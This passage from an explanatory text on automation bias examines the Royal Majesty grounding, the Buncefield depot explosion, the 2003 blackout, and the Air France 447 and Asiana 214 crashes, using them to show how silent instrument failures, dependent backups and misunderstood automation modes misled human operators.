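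Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, which fits the idea that people accept a machine's output partly to save effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help, though it was only 75 pence.

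People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate even though they rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but for fewer than half of the participants, and they could not assign attitudes at random. Scepticism improved accuracy partly because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With an AI that erred once in 100 figures, rejecting correct ones would do more harm.

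Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

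## The Royal Majesty, 1995, and Buncefield, 2005: instruments that failed without warning

In Skitka's flight experiment the gauges were always right, so students who doubted the automated aid could catch its mistakes by checking the gauges. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* and the supervisors of the Buncefield fuel depot in England could not rely on their instruments in the same way. The ship's satellite receiver lost its signal and a tank gauge at the depot stuck, but both displays kept showing believable numbers, silent failures like the one on the Miami controllers' screens in 1976. Both places had backups, but some used the same bad data, and people had disabled or ignored the rest.

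### The *Royal Majesty* loses its satellites

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening, it ran onto a shoal 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, and tugs pulled the ship free the following night, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) rules out weather and fatigue as factors, and the only faulty navigation equipment was a cable.

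The cable connected the antenna to the ship's GPS receiver, which calculates a position from satellite signals. It lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes into the voyage, it came loose from its connector. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good.

The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for wind or current, and a wind from the east-north-east was pushing the ship sideways. The error grew to 17 miles over about 33 and a half hours, or about half a mile an hour, which is too slow for anyone on a bridge to feel.

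When the change happened, the receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. It then displayed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. These letters were much smaller than the position figures. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, so the officer probably did not hear the chirp. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

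The NTSB describes the receiver's warning as small letters. It found that officers plotted the ship's position every hour with figures from this receiver, so they had the letters in front of them about 30 times. All of them testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage, although they had seen them before and knew what they meant. A later retelling on Marine Link instead describes a warning light flashing continuously in a chart room that officers seldom visited at sea, but the NTSB describes no such light.

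The autopilot also steered by the receiver's figures. The receiver marked its data as invalid with a flag in each message, and its maker, Raytheon, assumed that other equipment would check the flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or an unchanging position, not estimates labelled as GPS data. The industry's data standard allowed both interpretations. The autopilot therefore followed the estimated position, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

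### An alarm that compared a calculation with itself

To catch bad position data, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart.

The officers knew this alarm well because the GPS signal had sometimes been poor, especially before the company moved the antenna in February 1995. When the signal was poor, the map jumped about on the screen, which the crew called "chopping". Chopping usually set off the loud alarm, so the officers had reason to think that the alarm would alert them to any trouble with the GPS. The NTSB identified this as a primary/backup inversion, a term used by Wiener and Curry. The officers relied only on the alarm, which was the backup, instead of checking the letters on the receiver, which were the primary indication.

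The alarm could not detect a clean loss of the satellite signal. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it used the same speed and compass instruments as the autopilot. If the ship had drifted a distance *D*, both estimates were wrong by *D*:

*difference* = (*true position* − *D*) − (*true position* − *D*) = 0

The difference stayed at about zero however far the ship drifted. Chopping had set off the alarm because it produced erratic positions, which disagreed with the autopilot's estimate. The officers were right that the alarm had worked before, but it had been responding to a different kind of fault.

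The ship carried a second position system, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and shared none of these inputs. The autopilot could take its position from either system but could not compare them. Near Bermuda, the two normally differed by up to a mile, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a wide margin. But if the ship drifted at a steady half mile an hour, even an alarm set at two miles would have gone off after roughly four hours, with more than a day left to correct the course.

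### The chances to notice

| Chance to notice | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The letters on the GPS receiver | Officers read the position and overlooked the letters |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | They came from the GPS, so they agreed with the planned track |
| Loran-C | The second officer regarded it as a spare in case the GPS failed, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two |
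| Depth sounder | Its alarm was at 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3 |
| The buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes | The chief officer saw a different buoy on the radar, at the time and place where he expected this one, and the glare of the sunset kept him from checking by eye |
| The next buoy | The second officer did not see it but told the master that he had |
| Radar | The second officer had reduced the range from 12 miles to 6, too short to show Nantucket, and the other radar was off |
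| A radio call from fishing boats | It conveyed no urgency and gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed the ship was |
| Lookouts | They reported a yellow light, high red lights and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action |

The depth sounder could have alerted the second officer perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship crossed other shoals first, and the alarm would have sounded several times at its usual 3-metre setting.

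The chief officer's testimony about Loran-C is hard to accept. He testified that he compared it with GPS at 17:00 and 18:00, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. By then the ship was probably about 14 miles off course to the west. Loran-C was correct when the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier.

The master tried to check the ship's progress by asking the chief officer three times about the first buoy and the second officer twice about the next one. A buoy is a good check because its position doesn't depend on the GPS. But the chief officer had identified the first buoy partly by where the GPS put the ship, and the second officer explained that he had reported the next one because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When the master visited the bridge at 22:00, the chart, the radar map and his officers'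 reports all agreed, but they all depended on the GPS.

Missing the letters on the receiver was an omission error. The second officer's conduct over the last two hours looks more like a commission error, since he kept to the automated track despite information that contradicted it. The red lights came from radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes, and are not normally visible from there. Switching the radar back to the 12-mile range would have shown him the island. The master switched the other radar to that range at about 22:20, after the ship suddenly veered. He ordered a turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could carry it out.

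Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reconstructed the grounding from the crew's point of view and argued that automation changes the nature of people's work. This perspective helps explain the earlier errors, because the navigation system had been accurate for about three years and a buoy had appeared on schedule. The perspective does less to explain the second officer's false report, which deprived the master of the one clue he had asked for.

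The NTSB put the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in its statement of the probable cause. It also blamed the company's training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. By contrast, its report on Flight 401 had left the autopilot out of the probable cause. By 1997 the board could cite experiments on monitoring and automation bias, including work by Parasuraman and Mosier.

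The second officer had learned the equipment from colleagues over three weeks, in ordinary conditions, and was not tested afterward. STN Atlas sold courses, but the cruise line had not bought one. The manufacturer warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested that in the next stage of development the "supervising of the navigation will be done automatically". The position alarm was already a limited form of automatic supervision, and it was part of the reason the officers had stopped supervising the system themselves.

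### Buncefield: a gauge that stuck 14 times

Shortly after 6 a.m. on Sunday 11 December 2005, a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hertfordshire. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire, the largest in peacetime Britain, spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but the outcome might have been worse on a working day, because the depot was next to a large industrial estate. The regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency, could publish their full account of the causes, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), only after the criminal trials.

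The petrol came from Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. It had been filling from a pipeline since 18:50 the previous day. At 03:05 its gauge stuck, and the level on the control-room screen stopped rising. The tank overflowed at about 05:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by 06:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm button. The alarm button started a water pump, which probably produced the spark.

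The tank was filling while its gauge showed a constant level, which would be a normal reading for a tank that nobody was filling. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline's rate before a late increase, the tank would have taken in about 1,400 cubic metres between the gauge sticking and the overflow, nearly a quarter of its capacity. A supervisor who knew the flow rate could have worked out that the reading was impossible, but the control room had no display of the flow in this pipeline.

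The tank had three alarms set at successively higher levels, all triggered by the gauge's reading. When the gauge stuck below the lowest alarm level, none of them could go off.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of the tank and letting it settle again, and at other times called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it, but nobody established why it kept sticking. The supervisors recorded only some of these incidents as faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. After each quick repair, the gauge appeared to work again, which removed the immediate reason to investigate.

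### Why the supervisors waited for an alarm

The supervisors often let a tank fill until an alarm went off, then took action, such as diverting the fuel to another tank. The eight supervisors each used the alarms differently. Some let the level pass the second alarm, and when space was short they occasionally went beyond the third. The written procedures did not cover how to choose a tank or whether supervisors could ever deliberately fill one past an alarm.

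The supervisors had little information to plan with. Three pipelines supplied the site, but the supervisors controlled only one. Staff elsewhere ran the other two, including the one that filled Tank 912, and the supervisors could not see whether those lines were running or how fast. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the line to Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. They could in theory estimate the flow from how fast a tank filled, but the estimate would be wrong if the tank was also supplying road tankers.

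There was also less room for error than there had once been. The amount of fuel passing through the terminal had increased fourfold since the late 1960s, with much of the growth coming after a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Staff moved deliveries between tanks to find space. They worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and with overtime sometimes reached 84 hours in a week. (They also resisted the hiring of another supervisor, because it would have reduced their overtime pay.)

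The supervisors monitored all the tanks on one screen, which could fully display only one tank at a time. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others, and the supervisors seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Relying on an alarm was attractive in these conditions because it spared them from watching several tanks at once. But if the gauge stuck, they could lose both an accurate reading and the alarm that would have prompted them to check it.

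The Buncefield supervisors depended on the gauges without trusting them much. They had brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full, and one supervisor had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. Wickens describes this gap between trust and dependence. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers thought their GPS was better than the alternatives, and might have behaved differently if they had known its weaknesses. The Buncefield supervisors already knew that their gauges stuck, so a warning not to over-trust them would have helped little without flow readings, more tank space or a gauge that worked.

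### The missing padlock

Tank 912 also had a high-level switch that did not use the gauge. If the petrol rose too far, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight hanging from the switch. This would raise a magnet, which would trigger an alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever lifted the magnet and set off the alarm, as a full tank would. The lever then had to return to horizontal for the switch to work. It could also go below horizontal, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, sold the same design for detecting low levels. On a high-level switch, the lower position had no use and disabled the device. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal.

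TAV did not make the padlock's purpose clear to its customers. Motherwell's staff, who installed the switch in July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. None of the depot's staff knew that the switch needed it, so they could hear the alarm sound during a test and not realise that the lever had dropped afterwards and disabled the switch.

It's hard to call this automation bias, since supervisors had no display that would have shown them the switch wasn't working. The organisations had more opportunity to find out. TAV could have designed out the lower position, Motherwell could have asked what the padlock did, and the company that ran the site could have reviewed the new switch before using it. Staff had also kept using Tank 912 for about three months in 2004 when they knew its previous switch was broken. The control-room screen also had an emergency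 stop button that nobody had ever connected, and some supervisors did not know this.

Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. Total UK, which ran the site day to day, was fined £2.6 million, and Motherwell was fined £1,000. The judge attributed the failings to slackness, inefficiency and a "more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". Unlike many uses of "complacent", this one referred to companies, and the 14 failures that nobody had properly investigated were independent evidence for it.

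### The 2003 blackout

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had too many alarms, the operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, received none on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 and took this to mean that all was well. Their alarm software had stalled shortly after 14:14, and no separate alarm warned them, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The pens on some paper charts kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. Technicians restarted the main server and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working. Neighbouring companies telephoned about power lines that had shut down, and an operator dismissed one report because it did not match FirstEnergy's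 own information. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected the alarm software. By then three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and gone out of service. The resulting blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

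### When a backup is independent

The value of a backup depends on how likely it is to fail at the same time as the main instrument:

*P*(both fail) = *P*(main fails) × *P*(backup fails, given that the main has failed)

If a main instrument and its backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action when needed, and their failures are unrelated, both will be out of action 1 time in 10,000. But if the backup takes its data from the main instrument, it will fail whenever that instrument does, so the chance that both fail is still 1 in 100.

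The three alarms on Tank 912 were of this kind, and so was the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm once the satellite signal had gone. FirstEnergy's backup server could take over from a broken computer, but when a program stalled, the backup inherited the stalled program. Whether a backup is independent therefore depends on the fault. The ship's alarm, for example, could detect chopping but not a loose cable.

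Loran-C and the high-level switch were independent of the instruments they backed up, but they failed as backups because of what people did with them. At Buncefield, the same contractor looked after the gauge and the switch, and the same poor system for recording faults covered both. Two devices with separate sensors and wiring can still fail together if one organisation misunderstands or neglects them both. The British regulators also noticed that each device's weakness increased the reliance on the other, since the unreliable gauge made the switch more important and the disabled switch left only the gauge.

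### Four remedies and what became of them

| Remedy | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Status alarm | Alerts operators when an instrument or alarm system stops working | Faults that produce a normal-looking signal, such as a stuck gauge |
| Independent sensor | Measures the same thing by other means | Its own hidden faults, which may come to light only in an emergency |
| Comparison of sources | Alerts operators when two readings disagree | Errors that both readings share |
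| Proof testing | Sets off a safety device on purpose to see if it works | Faults that arise after the test or because of it |

Comparing positions from two sources would have protected the *Royal Majesty* best, because the ship already carried both receivers. In its 1997 report, the NTSB recommended that STN Atlas build this comparison into future systems, and asked the US Coast Guard to propose it as an international requirement. It also recommended that engineers work out what would happen if each component of a system failed. STN Atlas had already begun a narrower fix, programming its systems to a newer version of the data standard and making sure that nobody connected them to receivers capable of dead reckoning. This deals with the fault that grounded the ship, but does not provide a second position to check against if GPS is wrong for some other reason.

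Britain concentrated on independent protection against overfilling. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* explains that the board that investigated Buncefield recommended a high-integrity system for this purpose, and that a group of industry representatives and regulators suggested a method for deciding how reliable it should be. Analysts using the method consider each layer of protection in turn and estimate how often an accident would get past all of them. Their estimate is reliable only if the layers are independent. An analyst who counted Tank 912's gauge and its three alarms as four layers would have greatly overestimated the tank's safety.

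The Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of industry, unions and regulators, then took over the work and published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. By 2011 it had agreed on higher standards for every British site that stored large volumes of petrol, and on a programme to upgrade the sites. The regulators' report also endorsed a conclusion from the inquiry into a 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City, that such protection should not rely on an operator responding to an alarm. This is sensible for a tank, where closing a valve is nearly always safe, but it would be harder to apply to a ship, which may have no equally simple safe action.

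Automatic protection makes proof testing more important, because a switch that should act once in many years can be dead for most of them without anyone noticing. If a device fails silently once every *M* years on average, and staff test it every *T* years and repair any fault they find, it will be out of action for roughly this share of the time:

*T* ÷ (2 × *M*)

If a device fails once every ten years on average, it will be out of action about 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests. These figures assume that each test leaves the device working. At Buncefield, the lever could be left in the wrong position after any test, so more frequent tests might not have helped. TAV's remedy after the accident was a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, whether or not anyone has read the instructions.

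NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires the organisations that run the North American grid to have a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails. One kind is a heartbeat monitor, which raises an alarm when a regular signal from the software stops. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stall in the alarm software should not also stop the monitor, a condition that FirstEnergy's backup server could not have met. A heartbeat monitor would probably not have caught the fault at Buncefield, however, because the control room was still receiving a reading from the stuck gauge. Detecting that fault would have required a check on whether the measured level was changing as fast as the pipeline was filling the tank. Later versions of the depot's gauging system could make this comparison, but the site had not upgraded.

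## Air France 447 and Asiana 214: pilots, manual skill and automation they did not understand

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Its speed sensors had failed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s satellite receiver had failed silently. Two pilots took over an aircraft whose engines and controls worked normally, but it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

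Four years later, on 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco and three passengers died. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots thought the automation was controlling their speed, but it had stopped.

### Air France 447: a stall that nobody named

An airliner's instruments calculate its speed from the air pressure in small forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. Ice crystals probably blocked these probes as Air France 447 cruised at 35,000 feet, according to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two, and this display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

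The loss of speed data also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. On an A330 the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to one of several sets of rules, called laws. Under normal law the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. (A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep and it loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose.) When the computers reject the speed readings they switch to alternate law, which warns of a stall but does not prevent one, so pulling back on the same stick can stall the aircraft.

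The captain was on a rest break. The copilot at the controls, who had 2,936 flying hours, raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot applied full power and kept raising the nose until the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

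The warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need a good flow of air, and the warning cannot sound without a valid angle. Airbus designed this logic to prevent false alarms, but the aircraft was falling so steeply, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, that the measured speeds dropped below the limit. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he then raised the nose, and the warning stopped.

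A pilot who took silence as a good sign would therefore have learned to do the wrong thing. The flaw probably also confused the captain, who returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and heard the warning start and stop. It does not explain why neither copilot mentioned the warning during the preceding 54 seconds, when it sounded correctly and without interruption. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the warning became intermittent.

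We can only partly guess why they did not respond, since the recorders could not capture what the pilots were looking at. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning, so they may not have registered another noise. The copilot at the controls seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, and he may have shared a common belief, true of normal law, that an Airbus could not stall.

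He may also have followed a faulty instruction from the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the speeds became inconsistent and later came back by themselves in a different mode, calling for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The aircraft's nose stayed close to the pitch bar, on average slightly above it, and the BEA thought it likely that the bar influenced him. If so, he made a commission error, and the bar's return had made its instruction more believable by suggesting that the data behind it were sound again.

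The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it to the crew. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the change of flight control law. Air France had a procedure for unreliable speed, but neither copilot called for it. They had never practised it, or any hand-flying, at high altitude. They had done their simulator stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the stall warning. In cruise, an aircraft flies within about 1.5 degrees of the angle of attack that triggers the warning.

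Hand-flying the aircraft required the copilot to understand how it behaved, but not to be exceptionally dexterous. Even in alternate law, the A330 practically holds itself level in pitch, so he mainly had to keep the wings level and leave the nose alone.

Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice crystals could block the probes, and Air France had fitted the first replacements to another aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash. They considered the remaining risk acceptable because a procedure existed, but they had not checked whether that safeguard worked. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure and had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, which makes it harder to attribute the accident to two unusually poor pilots.

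### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that did nothing

Asiana 214 approached the runway on a clear morning, with the runway visible and three pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, and his instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves, and they were too high.

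To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode called flight level change. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel, and he had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

That put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD. Boeing designed HOLD so that pilots could adjust the power by hand without switching the autothrottle off, according to *Automation exceptions and flight path management* by Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB. Cox calls HOLD an exception to a system that pilots thought of as working full time. Informa Markets describes the result of this exception as a paradox.

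| State of the autothrottle | If the aircraft gets too slow |
|---|---|
| Speed mode | It adds power to keep the selected speed |
| Disconnected | It "wakes up" and adds power |
| HOLD | It does nothing, and a pilot has to add power |

So an autothrottle that a pilot had disconnected would have protected the aircraft better than one that was still connected. The trainee had seen the wake-up feature in a simulator and was astonished by it. According to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), he told investigators he believed the autothrottle was "always working", but he was not so confident in his knowledge of it and felt he should study more.

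Many other 777 pilots had the same misunderstanding. Boeing's manual was unclear about HOLD, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator demonstration did not show that HOLD could prevent the autothrottle from waking up. One instructor had discovered the problem in flight and warned his classes, including the trainee's, but nobody put his warning in the manuals or passed it to Boeing. The trainee had at least heard the warning once, in class, whereas at Three Mile Island engineers' warnings had not reached the operators.

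The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, and none of them noticed it. The NTSB's full report, which Lacagnina (2014) quotes at length in *Mismanaged Descent*, cites research showing that pilots frequently miss such changes, especially unexpected ones. An informal habit at Asiana nearly saved the crew. Pilots there often switched both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turned one back on. Having both off would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, but this crew never had both off at the same time.

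The misunderstanding explains why the trainee stopped managing the power, but not why nobody looked at the speed. The engines idled for 70 seconds, and the instructor didn't push the thrust levers forward until 28 seconds after the speed fell below the intended 137 knots. By 500 feet the aircraft was descending too fast with too little power, and Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. They continued, as crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches. The speed had fallen to 103 knots when the stall warning came, seconds before impact.

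### How much of it was over-reliance?

News reports of the NTSB's verdict led with over-reliance. GBH's *NTSB* (2014) quotes the acting chairman, Christopher Hart, who told the board's meeting that the crew "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand". The formal finding gives over-reliance a smaller role. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists four causes: a mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, inadequate monitoring of speed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It gives "automation reliance" as one of four reasons for the inadequate monitoring, along with expectancy, workload and fatigue.

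AINonline's *Asiana Critical Boeing 777s Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that, before the NTSB gave its verdict, Boeing argued that the pilots' actions and departures from procedure had kept the autothrottle from resuming control. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but said the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this autothrottle behaviour, according to KQED. The NTSB named the system's complexity, and both companies' inadequate descriptions of it, as a contributing factor.

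That division seems fair. Pilots have to know their airspeed whatever the autothrottle is doing, and this crew had it displayed in front of them. But when a system protects against low speed in most states, including when it is disconnected, pilots learn to expect protection in all of them.

Asiana had also taught them to depend on it. Its policy was to use as much automation as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides. The trainee had nearly 9,700 flying hours but had never made a visual approach in a real 777 without vertical guidance from the ground, and he found the prospect stressful. The NTSB concluded that with more hand-flying he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. This is plausible, though it can't be tested, and hand-flying practice would not have taught him what HOLD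 meant.

### Hands and heads

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer used. Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade much faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

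Airline pilots keep flying, but automation can leave them with little to do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's guidance, then by hand from the basic instruments. About every two minutes a researcher asked whether they were thinking about the flight.

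| | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed more than 10 knots off during arrival | 4 of 48 assignments | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude more than 300 feet off during arrival | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Time spent thinking about something else | 20.0% | 11.7% | 6.9% |

The differences in speed and altitude were not statistically significant, and pilots who rarely practised did about as well as those who practised more. Only two of the 16 ever turned off both the autopilot and the flight director to practise. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skill was mostly intact but had declined somewhat. It was weakest when pilots had to abandon a landing, a busy manoeuvre in which those flying by hand missed 14 of 64 speed assignments.

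The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle. Without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with less than 1,000 feet for the misses in the table. None of them ever practised this kind of navigation. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures when the researchers disabled the system that announces them and blocked the speed sensors, so that every display showed the same wrong speed.

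Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that supervising a machine attentively preserves skill, but it is a correlation among 16 volunteers. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who regularly navigated by hand, so it cannot show how much skill the volunteers had lost. All 16 had been thoroughly trained to fly without automation, and younger pilots may have less skill to retain.

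A larger study found a greater decline in hand-flying skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, followed the guidance beam less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The two studies' results are compatible because Casner's team counted only large deviations, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small ones. The Air France copilot was in the at-risk group, having made one landing in the 30 days before the accident.

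However, the Air France crew misread their situation and the Asiana crew misunderstood an automation mode, so neither accident was mainly a failure of fine control. Both crews needed the kind of skill that Casner and colleagues found weakest, and an hour of flying by hand in good weather only partly exercises it.

### Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots or computers should have final authority. CSET describes Airbus's limits as "hard" because the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range. Boeing's limits are "soft", so a pilot who insists can override them. CSET argues that each approach has its own risks but works if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

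The accidents broadly support this. Airbus's stall protection works until a fault disables it, and pilots must then handle a danger they have rarely faced. Boeing's HOLD mode leaves the thrust levers where the pilot puts them, even when the pilot does not realise what moving them has done. CSET reports a concern that Airbus's protective approach erodes pilots' skills. But Asiana's own rules made its pilots similarly dependent on automation in a Boeing, so an airline's policy may matter as much as the manufacturer's design philosophy.

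The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, were a different kind of failure. They killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically to prevent a stall, and it could act on a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the first crew's manuals, so they were fighting a function they did not know existed and could hardly have trusted it too much.

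After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond, but the second crew still lost control. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would react to MCAS in a particular way, and the NTSB found that the crews responded differently. In CSET's view, Boeing also broke its own principle of designing for what pilots have learned from past training and experience. Training pilots to be vigilant would not have corrected any of these problems.

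### More hand-flying, on paper

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA issued a safety alert urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Such alerts are only advice, and the FAA does not write Asiana's policies. The same year, a working group of regulators and industry found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and hesitated to intervene. It recommended that airlines build their policies around managing the aircraft's path, with whatever mix of automation and hand-flying that required. The FAA issued full guidance on this in November 2022, also as advice.

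In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana for more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. In a separate letter, it asked the FAA for better training on the 777's autothrottle, a review of the design, and a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the existing one was meant for cruise and came too late.

In January 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that the FAA could not readily determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. It also lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well they did so or how well they monitored automation. Without those figures, no one can tell whether advice to fly by hand has changed what pilots do. Airlines also have good reasons to limit hand-flying, because it adds workload in crowded airspace and practising with passengers aboard adds a small risk to those flights in order to reduce a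 rare risk later.

A US rule issued in November 2013 gave airlines until March 2019 to start training pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and other upsets. The rule was largely a response to a commuter airline crash near Buffalo in 2009. It also covers hand-flying with unreliable speed readings, which the Air France copilots had never practised at altitude. European regulators adopted similar requirements.

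Simulator training can teach the manoeuvre more easily than it can reproduce the surprise. The BEA pointed out that trainees usually know roughly which failure is coming, so they never have to recognise it while startled. Some evidence suggests that less predictable training helps. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained ten pilots with varied, unannounced control problems and ten with predictable ones. When an unfamiliar problem surprised them, the first group were faster to apply what they had learned. The study was too small to settle how long the benefit lasts.

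Regulators are now deciding how to treat AI in the cockpit. A 2024 FAA roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, which are much harder to certify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a pilot, AI that works in a team with one, and more autonomous systems. In November 2025 it proposed detailed requirements for the first two. A study EASA published in 2025 concluded that, in today's cockpits, having one pilot at the controls during cruise could not be shown to be as safe as having two. Air France 447 does not clearly support either side of the debate over smaller crews, since the second copilot noticed the climb but could not stop it.

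### What the safety record can be credited to

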